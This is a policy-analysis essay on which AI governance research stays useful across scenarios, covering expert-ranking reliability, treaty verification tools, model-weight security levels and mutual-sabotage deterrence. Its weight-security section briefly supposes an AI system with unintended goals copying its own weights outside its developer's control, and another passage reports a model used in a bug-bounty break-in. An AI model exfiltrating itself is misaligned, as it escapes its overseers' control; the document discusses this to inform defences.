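CFG selected its policies from a longlist of more than forty. Evaluators judged each policy for urgency, political tractability, difficulty of implementation and performance across the scenarios. They also gave their overall confidence in recommending it, and each chose a top ten. CFG kept twenty policies that did well across the scenarios, giving extra weight to those that evaluators recommended with high confidence and often included in their top ten. If at least three evaluators saw a serious downside to a policy in particular scenarios, CFG flagged it as potentially controversial.

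Three of the twenty recommendations are close to technical AI governance. CFG considers foundational safety science very urgent because it thinks Europe can't influence global standards without real research ability. It recommends starting now on a high-security data centre under European control, since building one takes years. It also wants Europe to develop verification infrastructure, including hardware tracking, secure computation and logs that reveal tampering, so that Europe could act as a trusted third party between rivals.

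CFG contradicts the common claim more directly than Barnett and Scher do, because it includes verification infrastructure among the twenty policies it presents as useful in all five scenarios. Its account of Arms Race suggests one reason. Near-disasters could push the great powers into an uneasy balance, in which Europe and neutral countries set up monitoring and audits. This is plausible, but it means the scenario contains some cooperation, so a race without any would be a harder test.

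Verification also has a less obvious use in Plateau, where CFG expects policy to focus on spreading the benefits of AI and managing misuse. Domestic regulators might want the services of a trusted third party, but that would be a different job from acting as an intermediary between the US and Chinese governments.

CFG's assessments can be generous. It calls the measure at the top of its list, a unified European capital market, critical in Big AI and Arms Race, essential in Takeoff, important in Diplomacy, and valuable but less urgent in Plateau. With grades like these, almost any sensible measure would count as robust. The grades could still help to rank measures, but a funder also needs to know in which scenarios the money would achieve almost nothing.

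CFG also warns against picking single measures from the list. A shared European AI laboratory, for example, would need computing power that another of the twenty policies would provide. If the measures are this interdependent, each one's score depends on Europe also adopting others. A policy that is robust as part of the full set may not be robust alone, and governments rarely adopt twenty recommendations together.

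### Where the results agree

All three exercises support security work, but of different kinds. Barnett and Scher give good marks to protecting algorithmic secrets, while Delaney and colleagues consider the cybersecurity of AI developers in general. CFG recommends a secure data centre and AI-powered defences for critical infrastructure, partly to make Europe less dependent on others. A team could work on one of these for years without helping much with the rest. Still, they share a good deal of engineering, and the agreement among the exercises is a reason to doubt that security research is useful only in a race.

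The results for verification are more mixed. CFG counts it as robust, and Barnett and Scher find its closest equivalent helpful in three of four scenarios. Both results suggest that verification has some value without a treaty, although neither shows how much.

The scenario exercises barely test evaluation science, because neither set includes a scenario defined by domestic regulation. Light-Touch is closer to having none. CFG treats European regulation as part of the background and proposes changes to it, so it can't compare worlds with and without such laws. The closest results are that forecasting model capabilities is moderately helpful in all four of MIRI's scenarios, and that safety science is on CFG's list. Both suggest that measuring what AI can do has uses beyond checking whether companies obey the law.

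The exercises also have different goals. Barnett and Scher mainly want to prevent extinction, Delaney and colleagues consider three severe dangers, and CFG wants to strengthen Europe's position. Brokering between great powers could be excellent for Europe even if another broker would have done equally well. A funder who cares about the whole world should therefore give that policy less credit than CFG does.

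The groups also did not work in isolation, so when they agree, they may partly be repeating assumptions they share. Barnett and Scher name the 2024 comparison of three strategies and Reuel and colleagues' catalogue as the work most similar to their own. CFG exchanged ideas with other scenario projects while writing its own scenarios.

### The effect of scenarios and wording

As with the invented payoffs, the result depends on which scenarios are listed. If Barnett and Scher had left out Light-Touch, which they consider untenable in the long run, eight of their eighteen questions would help in every scenario instead of six. The two additional questions concern monitoring known compute and reducing racing between nations. Monitoring is excluded only because it is not marked as helpful in Light-Touch, where governments by definition do little. Someone who expects governments to become more involved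 as AI grows more powerful could reasonably count it as robust.

The wording of a question also affects how many scenarios it is marked as helping in. The question of how a National Project would realise that its strategy is too dangerous is marked as helping in one scenario. The question of what safety plan would let "an AI project" build AI safely or notice that its strategy is too dangerous is marked as helping in three. The marks are consistent because the second question is broader, but much of the difference comes from naming the National Project in one question and leaving the project unspecified in the other. The same research might answer a good part of both.

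Broad measures have an advantage for the same reason. "Understanding and forecasting model capabilities" covers dozens of possible projects, and in any scenario at least one of them is likely to be of some use. But a team can't work on all of them, and the score for the general heading may not apply to the project it chooses, such as forecasting how well AI will write software in two years. Half of CFG's twenty policies extend beyond AI into areas such as energy, defence and finance, and broad economic reforms of this sort would be worth considering in almost any future.

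AI Futures Project's *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy* recommends a more demanding test, which is to write out a plausible story in which a proposal makes the world better. The group argues that many AI policy proposals fail because writing the story exposes difficulties that an abstract argument hides. For a verification tool in a race, the story would have to include who installs it, why a rival lets them, and what anyone does with the result. A broad heading can't pass this test without being made specific, but an imaginative writer can make almost anything work in a story, so the plausibility of each step still needs an outside check.

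### How reliable expert rankings are

Experts might give different marks even when the scenarios are well chosen and the questions are precise. The best recent evidence on this comes from technical AI safety. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) wanted to test whether AI models can recognise good research proposals, so they needed to know how well human experts agree.

Baig and colleagues had an AI model write 135 proposals for technical safety research. Ten safety researchers, with six months to four years of experience, scored them from 1 to 5. Four researchers worked on each set of three proposals. They first scored alone, then discussed disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. Baig and colleagues compared the preferences of researchers from different pairs, so that two people who had just persuaded each other wouldn't count as agreeing independently.

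Before the discussions, the researchers agreed on which of two proposals was better 53% of the time, hardly more than chance. Discussion alone didn't help, since agreement across all the revised judgments was 49%. Agreement was clearly better than chance only when a researcher reported strong confidence after discussion. It was 68% in those cases, which made up 65 of 353 comparisons. Baig and colleagues then kept only confident judgments where the scores differed by at least two points. They estimate that experts agree 77% of the time on the 92 pairs of proposals in their final test.

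The recorded discussions help explain why agreement was so low. In 17% of cases one researcher had misread the proposal, which is easy to correct. But 23% of the disagreements came from different expectations about the facts, such as how well a technique would carry over to new situations. Another 21% came from weighing importance, tractability and novelty differently. People who rate governance work by scenario face all these problems and must also guess how governments would behave in a future that may never occur.

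On the forum LessWrong, a reader of *TASTE* objected that the judges had too few resources to form a considered opinion. The objection has some force, because researchers had ninety minutes to score fifteen proposals on their own, about six minutes per proposal. The people behind the scenario exercises presumably thought for much longer.

But low agreement also occurs in other studies. In *Learning to Predict Future-Aligned Research Proposals with Language Models* (2026), three graduate students who had reviewed for conferences judged each of sixty pairs of proposals, with one proposal in each pair from a language model and the other from a published paper. All three agreed in only 5–12% of cases. Many of the proposals were probably close in quality, which makes disagreement more likely and less important.

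*TASTE* can't be used to estimate the error rate of the scenario exercises, because its ten researchers compared technical proposals, often on the same topic. The choice between emergency planning and measuring the US lead is much coarser, and coarse choices may be easier. Widening the minimum gap between scores in *TASTE* from one point to two raised agreement by 15 percentage points. In MIRI's table, the difference between two questions that each help in all four scenarios therefore deserves little weight. The difference between either of them and a question that helps in only one deserves more, unless the wording explains it.

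The study also supports CFG's decision to record evaluators' confidence and give it weight. Confidence seems to be most informative after judges have discussed their reasons. Barnett and Scher's marks have just two grades and no measure of confidence, so a reader can't tell a firm judgment from a guess. Using an AI model as the judge wouldn't solve the problem yet, because the best model that Baig and colleagues tested matched the experts' choices 60% of the time, and almost all the others were close to chance.

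Agreement between experts would not show that they were right, and nobody has checked these rankings against events. The exercises are recent, so it is too early to know whether most of the futures they describe will happen. The scenarios may also become outdated before they can be tested fairly. GO-Science has already had to update a set it produced in 2023.

The paper on research proposals scores them by how closely they match research that appeared later, and people who rate governance work could partly check their ratings in a similar way. They could name specific tools, write down who they expect to use each one in which scenario, and see after three years whether governments and companies took up the tools that ranked highly. That wouldn't show how much good those tools did.

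## Treaty verification outside a treaty

Verification is a collection of separate tools. People already use some of them for reasons unrelated to a treaty, but others would probably go unused without one. The common claim is most plausible for verification, since without a treaty there seems to be nothing to check. The scenario exercises gave some reason to doubt the claim, but they rated verification as a single item, so they couldn't show which tools would be useful without a treaty.

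### What a verifier has to establish

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a RAND working paper, considers rules on large-scale AI work, which it defines as work that occupies thousands of high-end chips for several months. A rule might require developers to test their strongest models for dangerous abilities, disclose how much compute they used, or stop training altogether. In each case, the verifier's main difficulty is finding out what models, data and code the chips were using.

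The owners and users of large clusters would first declare, in confidence, what hardware they have and what they use it for. The verifier would then have to establish that the declared uses are as stated and obey the rule, and that there are no undeclared uses. A developer could cheat in four ways. It could lie about a training run, or describe the run accurately and hope the verifier doesn't notice that it breaks the rule. It could also do secret work on chips the verifier knows about, or build a data centre the verifier doesn't know about.

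A sensible cheat will choose the method least likely to be discovered, so a verification system is only about as strong as its weakest check. If inspectors would catch 95% of false declarations but find only 20% of hidden data centres, raising the 95% to 99% would achieve almost nothing.

Outside a treaty, though, a user often needs only one of these checks. An export-control agency wants to know where chips are, regardless of what they compute. A domestic regulator may already know where a company's data centres are, but want proof that the model the company tested is the one it sells. A single component can therefore be useful to either of them long before a complete treaty verification system exists.

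### Six layers

Baker and colleagues group more than twenty verification techniques into six layers. Each layer could in principle be enough for all the checks, so a verifier who used several would have backups.

One layer is security features inside AI chips. With secure boot, a chip runs only approved system software, and that software could make the chip sign a record of every job, showing which code and data went into a model. Confidential Computing lets two parties run an agreed program on data that neither reveals to the other. A verifier could use it to test a model without seeing the weights or showing the developer the test questions. Nvidia, Huawei and Google have built or announced versions of Confidential Computing.

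These features show most clearly what a chip computes, but their security record is poor. In 2020 a graduate student with a laptop broke a highly certified Intel security module. Intel counted 55 vulnerabilities in 2024 across its own and AMD's technologies of this kind. Manufacturers usually can't repair flawed hardware after selling it, and replacing four million chips at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

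Network taps avoid this problem because they are separate devices that both sides can take apart and inspect. They copy a random sample of the data passing between chips, so an analyst can compare the sample with the declared job. Engineers could fit some versions to existing chips, but to capture all the traffic they would have to redesign proprietary parts next to the chips. A tap also can't read encrypted data without the key.

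Analog sensors measure a data centre's power draw, heat or electromagnetic emissions. A verifier can use these readings to estimate how much computation took place and check whether the declared jobs account for all of it. A trusted cluster would then re-run randomly chosen pieces of the declared work to see whether the results match. Because the estimates are imprecise, a small amount of secret computing could go undetected. That amount becomes more dangerous over time, as better algorithms do more with the same amount of computing.

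The other three layers rely on people. In a whistleblower programme, employees could see some of their employer's declarations and would meet the verifier in person at regular intervals, which makes them harder to silence. Inspectors would interview staff within a narrow, agreed scope and look for inconsistencies. National intelligence agencies could use human sources, intercepted communications and hacking, and may not need the other side's consent.

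All three depend on how many people a violation would involve. OpenAI's paper on GPT-4 lists 287 contributors, and Google's paper on Gemini lists 1,254. A government that hides a project will try to use far fewer people, and will choose and watch them carefully. AI could reduce the number needed by taking over engineering work, although people may still have to build the data centres and run the organisations.

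Baker and colleagues regard the layers that rely on people as the most readily available, though they can't say how reliable those layers would be. Whistleblower programmes and interviews are simple, have long precedents in other fields, and need little preparation, and intelligence agencies already exist. Baker and colleagues expect that determined states could get around the chip features, taps and sensors until researchers make substantial progress. The unsolved problems include confirming that a finished chip matches its published design, detecting data and code built to fool a partial re-run, and making tamper-proof enclosures for servers.

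*Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), from the University of Oxford and many other institutions, is more optimistic. It concludes that states could verify many agreements without speculative technology, and some with existing hardware. Both assessments can be right, because an agreement on a narrow matter requires fewer checks than a rule covering everything a country's AI chips do.

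### When inspectors can replace technology

Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, judged that the vast majority of the approaches they reviewed would need years of research. But they thought governments could probably verify many agreements even if the need arose very soon, because physical access can often make up for missing technology.

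Locating a country's AI chips is a simple example. One way is to build chips that can report their location securely. Another, which governments could use immediately, is to send inspectors to count the chips and install cameras so that none leave unnoticed.

Inspectors could also restrict the connections between chips, without needing to see any code. Chips that train a model together exchange enormous amounts of data, while chips that answer users' questions send out little more than text. If a group of 128 chips has fast internal connections but only a slow one to the outside, it can still serve users, but it can't efficiently join a larger training run. Scher and Thiergart think this would take only minor changes to existing equipment, plus physical access and monitoring.

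Physical access is a better substitute for technology that locates chips than for technology that checks what they have done. An inspector looking at a rack of chips can't tell what they are computing. To confirm a declared training run, somebody has to read the code or repeat part of the run on machines that both sides trust, and Scher and Thiergart call such machines "a tall order".

The urgency of verification research depends on how much intrusion governments will accept. If they are alarmed enough to admit each other's inspectors, they can start without most of the research, and its main benefit will be to make the checks less intrusive and harder to evade. If they would tolerate remote checks but not foreign inspectors, whether they can have a verifiable agreement could depend on the missing technology. Technical research may therefore do the most good when political will is moderate.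 Treating cooperation as a single scenario hides this because it combines both cases.

Some of the work needs to start early in either case. Scher and Thiergart's list includes tracking existing AI chips and the supply chain for new ones, building mutually trusted data centres, and protecting model weights. It also includes the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee (FlexHEG), a secure processor that sits beside an AI chip and can, for instance, compare the contents of the chip's memory with a declared job. In November 2024 they estimated that engineers could design and test one version in less than two years and then fit it to existing chips. If FlexHEGs aren't ready, inspectors can compensate, but they will struggle to find chips that no one has tracked since they were sold.

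### Which components need a treaty

The table sorts the main components by their likely uses in each scenario. The entries are judgements about who would want each tool, not research findings.

| Component | Cooperation | Race | Domestic regulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip location checks | Find undeclared clusters | Detect smuggling | Identify owners of large clusters |
| Confidential evaluation | Test a rival's model without seeing its weights | Little use | Audit a company's model |
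| Signed records of what chips ran | Check declarations | Set conditions on exported chips | Show that the tested model is the one in use |
| Whistleblower programmes and interviews | Expose state-backed cheating | Little use | Expose companies that break the law |
| National intelligence | Check a treaty partner | Watch a rival | Little use |
| Devices and clusters that hostile states both trust | Confirm what a rival's chips computed | Almost none | Almost none |

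Confidential evaluation already has a domestic user in the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that has piloted it with Anthropic, an AI developer, and OpenMined, a privacy technology nonprofit. Existing chips might not withstand an attack by a foreign government, but a regulator dealing with an ordinary company may not need that much protection.

Signed records could fill a gap in domestic law. According to the UN's *Verification of frontier AI* (2025), the EU, the United States and China have all set up audits by oversight bodies and require developers to report on their own systems. Self-reporting is weak evidence if a company can test one version of a model and release another. Interest in better evidence extends to China, where Tsinghua University published Dong's commentary *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*. It recommends tamper-evident records of which model ran, what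 tools it used and what it did.

The same records could be useful in a race. The United States restricts sales of advanced chips to whole countries, partly because it can't see what buyers do with them. Baker and colleagues suggest that if the government could verify how exported chips are used, it could replace some of these bans with narrower conditions. American companies could then sell more chips while the government kept them out of foreign military projects.

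The last row of the table differs from the others in whom the verifier can trust. Most of the unsolved problems that Baker and colleagues list had received little or no work by early 2025. They attribute this to the problems' unusual assumption that a government directs the chip designer, the manufacturer, the cloud company and the user to deceive the verifier together. A domestic regulator will rarely face such a conspiracy. It doesn't need to prove that a chip matches its published design if it trusts the designer, or to estimate computation from the electricity supply if it trusts the counters built into the chip.

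The common claim is wrong about verification as a whole but roughly right about a large share of the unsolved research. This makes choosing a problem harder, because regulators, companies and export-control agencies have reasons to pay for the components they can use themselves, so the components that are useful only under a treaty are both the most neglected and the riskiest to work on.

Splitting verification in two in the earlier example with invented payoffs makes the difference clearer. Suppose devices for hostile states score 12 under cooperation and 1 in each of the other scenarios, while signed records score 8 under cooperation and 5 in each of the others. At equal odds, signed records average 6, the same as evaluation science, and their largest regret is 4, compared with 5 for evaluation science. The devices average 4.67, with a largest regret of 7. A funder who wants each project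 to be robust would choose the records, but one who is building a portfolio might still support a team working on the devices, since no other option scores as high under cooperation.

Users who need the same function may still need different products. If an American company built a tracker to satisfy American export officials, Beijing would have good reason to suspect a hidden function in it, so the tracker might be worthless for a treaty. Baker and colleagues recommend that treaty devices have simple, open designs that both sides have vetted and perhaps developed together. Such devices take longer to produce, and the export officials may not wait. A team that wants its work to stay useful if the politics change could focus on parts that both versions need, such as a way to stop an attacker from extracting a chip's secret key.

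### Chip location in each scenario

Chip location checks are the clearest example of verification technology that governments want because of rivalry. Tavenner's *Should We Track AI Chips?* (2026) cites an estimate that smugglers brought more than 450,000 advanced AI chips into China in 2024 and 2025, despite American export controls. That would be enough for ninety clusters of 5,000 chips each.

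A trusted server can time a chip's reply, and a reply within ten milliseconds means the chip is at most 1,500 kilometres away. The chip signs its reply with a secret key, but a smuggler who extracts the key can use a computer near the server to reply in the chip's place. A smuggled chip that never goes online won't reply at all, which might arouse suspicion but wouldn't reveal where the chip is.

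The Chip Security Act, introduced in the US Congress in May 2025, would require a way to verify where exported chips are. The options include inspections, statements from companies, and signals that a chip sends when it comes online. The Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents chipmakers including Nvidia, opposed the bill in March 2026 and called its requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible".

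Bill Foster, a congressman who cosponsors the bill, disputes this. He told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia's representatives had assured him in technical discussions that chip tracking was feasible (Newsroom America, *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts*, 2026). They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia didn't respond to a request for comment. Both Foster and the industry association have an interest in the answer, so neither statement settles whether tracking would withstand a determined smuggler.

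In December 2025 Nvidia announced a related product, Fleet Intelligence, which lets customers monitor their chips across data centres and could indicate which country the chips are in. Nvidia wouldn't say whether the product could prevent smuggling. It is unlikely to help much when the customer is the smuggler, because the customer operates it.

In mid-November, Congress was negotiating the Chip Security Act as part of the annual defence bill, with a final text due in December (Rehman, 2026). *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, by Rehman, a blogger without legal training, examines the version that a House committee passed in March. That version lets the Commerce Department choose among the methods, including "periodic" inspection, which needn't be a surprise, so a company might have time to prepare for it.

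The same version would give the department up to a year to require techniques that are "feasible and appropriate on such date of enactment". If this wording survives, a method that is ready when the bill becomes law could soon be mandatory, but a better one finished six months later would need another rule.

The same technology would have to do more if countries cooperated. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose an agreement, led by the United States and China, to limit the scale of AI training, with chip tracking as part of its verification. An export official mainly needs to know which country a chip is in, but a treaty verifier would also have to rule out a secret cluster inside the country that owns the chips. Stopping smuggling now would still make verification easier later, because inspectors might have to find any chip that disappears from the records.

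Location data is least useful for domestic regulation. It could show a regulator who has enough chips for a large training run, but company records and cloud providers can often supply the same information. Foster next plans a bill that would require a licence to operate advanced AI chips, with a check before a chip could connect. This would make location data more useful, at least if the bill applied to American data centres. The proposed system is close to the compliance-locked chips that Baker and colleagues describe. Those chips can enforce a rule as well as verify compliance, so they need safeguards against abuse.

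Verifying chip location is thus useful in all three scenarios, although only modestly under domestic regulation. But people will disagree about whether it does good in a race. Those who think export controls make AI development safer will assign it a high payoff, while those who think the controls mainly deepen the rivalry may assign it a negative payoff, even if the technology works perfectly.

### Who pays for the research

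In 2025, Baker and colleagues wrote that little work was being done on their open problems, with two exceptions. The Survival and Flourishing Fund had granted $4.1 million for FlexHEG research in 2024, and Longview Philanthropy was expected to give $2–10 million for hardware mechanisms, not all of them for verification. These figures don't cover the whole field's funding, but they are small by industry standards. At $30,000 per chip, the 2024 grants would have bought about 137 AI chips.

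Demand has since grown. On 28 July 2026, leading figures from all the major AI developers asked the US government to support tools for deliberately pacing the most advanced AI development, according to Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China*. Government money would be especially valuable for the treaty-only components, which have no other obvious customer. A philanthropist who expects government funding could pay for early prototypes and leave the expensive manufacturing to governments. Baker and colleagues recommend a similar order: prototypes and pilot programmes, then attacks by expert teams, then mass production.

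### Washington and Beijing in late 2026

The two governments are talking, but they have not yet created much for a verifier to check. Besides the incident channel, their September summit produced a dialogue about the risks and benefits of AI, with a round of talks in November (Xinhua, *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue*, 2026). *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) notes that the summit ended without a formal AI agreement.

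US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 10 November that the US-China dialogue would cover how to assess advanced models before deployment and how to maintain human oversight, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models* (2026). A week later, the talks had not yet taken place, and public statements didn't explain who would staff the incident channel or what would happen after an alert (EconoTimes, *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear*, 2026). It is unclear what, if anything, the talks have produced.

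The subject of the dialogue is a good sign for some kinds of verification research. If the two governments promised to assess models before deployment, each would want evidence that the other had tested the model it actually deployed. Confidential evaluation and signed records could provide that evidence, and regulators could still use both at home if the talks failed.

Researchers from the two countries have gone further than their governments. On 24 November the Safe AI Forum, which supports international dialogue on AI safety, published a paper by Chinese and Western researchers. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song et al., 2026) examines how to turn broad governance goals into concrete claims that somebody can check. It discusses three complementary approaches: oversight-based, proof-based and infrastructure-based verification. The mechanisms differ in maturity, and Shih,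 Song and colleagues expect practical arrangements to need more research and testing, as well as involvement from public authorities and industry.

Another question is how the two countries could advance research that both would trust. For devices that hostile states must both accept, this may matter as much as the engineering, because each side would have another reason to refuse a design that the other developed alone. Joint work is harder to organise than a national project and more exposed to a sudden break in relations, so a team that takes it on should choose parts of the problem that each side could continue alone.

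## Weight security and monitoring beyond a race

People often treat weight security as something that matters in a race, because a state that is behind can catch up by copying a model's weights. Harjas (2026) argues in *The frontier labs are about to hand superintelligence to China* that a theft at the wrong moment would leave American companies with no lead to use for safety work.

Theft would also matter under a treaty. If the United States and China agreed to stop training models above a certain size, their existing models would become more attractive to steal because nobody would be allowed to train a replacement. A government could get a model above the limit by stealing one, and inspectors who watch data centres for large training runs might not detect it. Terrorist groups, which the treaty wouldn't bind, could steal one as well.

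Someone who steals a model's weights needs far less money to run the model than its developer spent training it. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) cites estimates that OpenAI's GPT-4 cost $78 million to train and less than half a cent per thousand tokens (fragments of words) to run. At that price, $78 million would pay for a stolen copy to write about 12 trillion words.

Domestic rules have the same weakness. A law can require a developer to train its model to refuse requests for help with biological weapons, but whoever steals the weights can train the refusals away.

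Weight security can also help stop an AI system from copying its own weights to a computer outside its developer's control, which it might do if it had goals the developer didn't intend. This use has little to do with politics. Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026), in *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, expect the defences against such copying to overlap substantially with those against foreign states.

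If a developer publishes a model's weights, nobody needs to steal them. In any political scenario, weight security is therefore most valuable when the models it protects are much more capable than the best open-weight models.

A race may make good security harder to achieve. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* (2025), the American think tank IFP argues that AI companies spend too little on security because each bears only a fraction of the harm a theft could cause, and a company that invests heavily while its competitors don't will fall behind. A law that bound all competitors would remove that disadvantage. Research on weight security could therefore find more users under domestic regulation than in a race, even though the threat of theft is greater in a race.

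### The five security levels

Most discussions of weight security use a scale that RAND developed after interviewing 32 experts from government, AI companies and the security industry.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Independent layers of defence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | – |
| 2 | Professionals looking for easy targets | – |
| 3 | Criminal syndicates, well-resourced terrorists and disgruntled employees | 2 |
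| 4 | Most standard operations by leading state hackers | 4 |
| 5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | 8 |

The higher levels make the weights much less convenient to use. At level 3, staff can use the weights only through software that makes copying difficult. Level 4 adds hardware that limits how fast data can leave. At level 5, all weights except the copies that serve customers are kept on a network with no outside connection. RAND said in 2024 that level 5 was "currently not possible" and would probably require help from national security agencies.

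The speed limit works because weights are much bigger than text. If a model's weights fill two terabytes and the only connection out carries 100 kilobytes a second, copying the weights would take 231 days, yet the connection could still carry about 16,000 words a second. A busy service that needed a connection a thousand times faster could have its weights stolen in under six hours. RAND's experts argued heatedly about such limits. Some thought them very useful and easy to live with, while others thought them ineffective and harmful to legitimate work.

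The experts largely agreed about levels 1 and 2 but disagreed deeply about levels 4 and 5. A few thought the level 3 measures would stop any attacker, while some believed no system could seriously hinder a top-priority operation by a leading state. The benefit of research aimed at level 5 is therefore much less certain than the benefit of bringing every developer up to level 3.

### Where developers and governments stand

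Two and a half years later, the leading American developers are still at about level 3. On 4 December 2026 the Financial Times reported that security reviews put OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below that level (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn*). Anthropic objected that RAND had made the assessments without access to its internal systems. But Anthropic had written in its August risk report that its safeguards did not cover sophisticated insiders or states using novel attacks, and that no leading developer could yet stop such attackers.

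Anthropic has its own scale, with names confusingly similar to RAND's. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes the measures against misuse as well as theft that Anthropic introduced with its model Claude Opus 4. These measures don't correspond to RAND's level 3.

Attackers don't always need a government's resources to break into an AI company. In July the startup Hacktron broke into OpenAI by taking over two employees' accounts, Harjas reports. *AI cybersecurity risks explode as Claude used to break into ChatGPT* (Rao, 2026) describes a break-in at OpenAI that used Anthropic's model and was part of a bug-hunting programme. Entering a company's systems is often a first step towards stealing its weights. *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026) reports that developers have started to recruit from American intelligence agencies to counter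 foreign spies.

Governments have required little. The European Union's AI Act requires adequate cybersecurity for general-purpose models with systemic risk but does not refer to RAND's levels. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) told agencies to form partnerships with "willing" companies, which might include sharing threat intelligence, helping to vet staff and staging mock attacks. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), an American policy proposal, objects that companies still decide for themselves how much protection is enough. It would have federal agencies define hazard levels for AI and the safeguards each level requires.

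The main public effort towards level 5 is the SL5 Task Force, a nonprofit whose participants include security staff from OpenAI and Anthropic. Its draft standard, by Thiergart and colleagues, assumes an attacker with the equivalent of 1,000 experts, several years and up to $1 billion. The task force wants developers to be able to reach level 5 by 2028 or 2029, and to switch it on within six months of deciding to.

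A developer can't do everything in those six months, so the draft concentrates on work that takes years. Chipmakers need that long to add security features, and buildings need shielding and controlled entrances from the start. Nobody knows whether private companies can vet their staff well enough without government help. It is also unclear whether anyone can secure a long-distance link between two data centres against a leading state. If not, staff would have to carry large amounts of data between sites on encrypted drives, which might make it impossible to train one model across several sites.

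Level 5 may arrive later than developers need it. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* considers it plausible that AI could fully automate the work of top research teams as soon as early 2027. In May 2026 the company doubted that isolated networks were feasible within one to two years. By October it had built a prototype to find out how much extreme security would reduce productivity, and it planned to run some systems in isolation soon. It had put less work into the physical protections.

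Even level 5 wouldn't protect everything worth stealing. US agencies say that six Chinese firms ran large distillation campaigns to extract capabilities from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026). Distillation means training a new model on another model's answers, so any model that answers the public is exposed to it. Research ideas are also hard to protect, because a brief conversation or a glimpse of a screen can reveal some of them. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) makes this point and proposes a separate set of five security levels for such ideas.

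### When better security does harm

In one kind of race, very good security could be dangerous. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, call it Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. It is close to the Threat of Sabotage scenario in MIRI's agenda, and the argument runs as follows:

1. A state that gets far ahead in AI threatens its rivals' survival. If it controls its AI it could dominate them, and if it loses control everybody is in danger.
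2. Rivals therefore have a strong reason to stop such a project before it succeeds.
3. They also have the means. They can spy on the project, use hackers or insiders to spoil a training run, attack the power or cooling and, as a last resort, bomb the data centre.
4. The state can't reliably protect the project. Burying a data centre could make construction take three to five times as long and push the total cost to several hundred billion dollars, and insiders could still sabotage it.
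5. Each state expects its rivals to disable any attempt at dominance, so it has less reason to make one.

Security strong enough to keep out a superpower would undermine this standoff, because a rival that expected to lose its ability to interfere would have a reason to attack while it still could. Hendrycks and colleagues compare such security to missile defence, which the United States and the Soviet Union limited by treaty in 1972 because it threatened the balance that discouraged a first strike. They suggest similar understandings against fortifying data centres, and warn that even rumours of fortification could alarm a rival.

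They still want developers to protect the weights from terrorists and from employees who might publish them on principle, because nobody can recall dangerous weights once they are public. But they would not try to keep out the most capable states. Doing that could take years and, they argue, would drive away talent, since Chinese nationals make up a double-digit percentage of researchers at most American AI companies. They want something like RAND's level 3 rather than level 5.

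How much security is too much depends on how rivals react. Suppose an upgrade lowers the chance of theft by 20 percentage points but makes a rival more likely to bomb the data centre. If an attack would be ten times as bad as a theft, the upgrade does more harm than good once it raises the chance of an attack by more than 2 points. Going from level 2 to level 3 hardly affects what a superpower can do, so it should add almost no risk of attack. Going to level 5 might easily add enough risk to do more harm than good. In the earlier example with invented payoffs, weight security did best in a race, with a score of 8. If Hendrycks and colleagues are right, its most ambitious version could score below zero there.

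Keeping level 5 in reserve doesn't remove the danger, because a rival that learned a developer had begun to switch it on would have up to six months to act before losing its chance.

A narrower design might help, such as a limit on how fast data can leave a building, which makes theft harder but doesn't stop anyone from attacking the building's power supply. Thiergart and colleagues already vary the physical protections depending on whether a developer worries mainly about stolen weights and keys or also about sabotage. Network protections are harder to make selective, because cutting every outside connection obstructs spies, thieves and saboteurs alike.

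### Doubts about mutual sabotage

The standoff may not be stable enough to be worth protecting. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that if AI projects became very resistant to sabotage, deterrence would depend on the threat of missiles alone, which would be dangerously unstable. Hendrycks and colleagues hope states will agree to prevent this. But companies have commercial reasons to fix their security flaws, and a government that asked them to leave some open would be helping other attackers too.

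Rivals would also need to know when a project had become threatening. In August, Anthropic disclosed an internal model that it had no plans to release, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). The company was less confident in its assessment of this model than in its assessments of earlier ones, because its most concrete tests no longer registered improvements. If a developer has trouble measuring its own model, a foreign intelligence agency could easily misjudge a project, and sabotage a harmless one or miss a dangerous one.

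Covert sabotage is a poor warning in any case. Hendrycks and colleagues point out that training runs are unpredictable even without bugs, which helps attackers hide. For the same reason, a government might blame a rival for an ordinary failure, or miss a real attack and so learn nothing from it.

*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) partly supports the picture. In its simplest model of the US-China race, mutual cooperation would produce the most economic growth, but both countries end up sabotaging each other, which fits the claim that states would resort to sabotage. But repeated rounds, powerful new weapons and the chance to strike first each make the situation less stable when added to the model. Cooperation against the spread of dangerous AI becomes possible only when the model includes risks that both countries share, such as misuse and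 loss of control. These results depend on assumed payoffs, which real governments may not have.

These doubts weaken the case for leaving AI projects open to foreign states, but they don't make level 5 safe. A frightened rival might attack a sealed project even if mutual sabotage had never been a reliable deterrent. The developers in the Financial Times report have barely reached level 3, so for now there is plenty of security work that neither side of the argument opposes.

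### Secrecy and concentrated power

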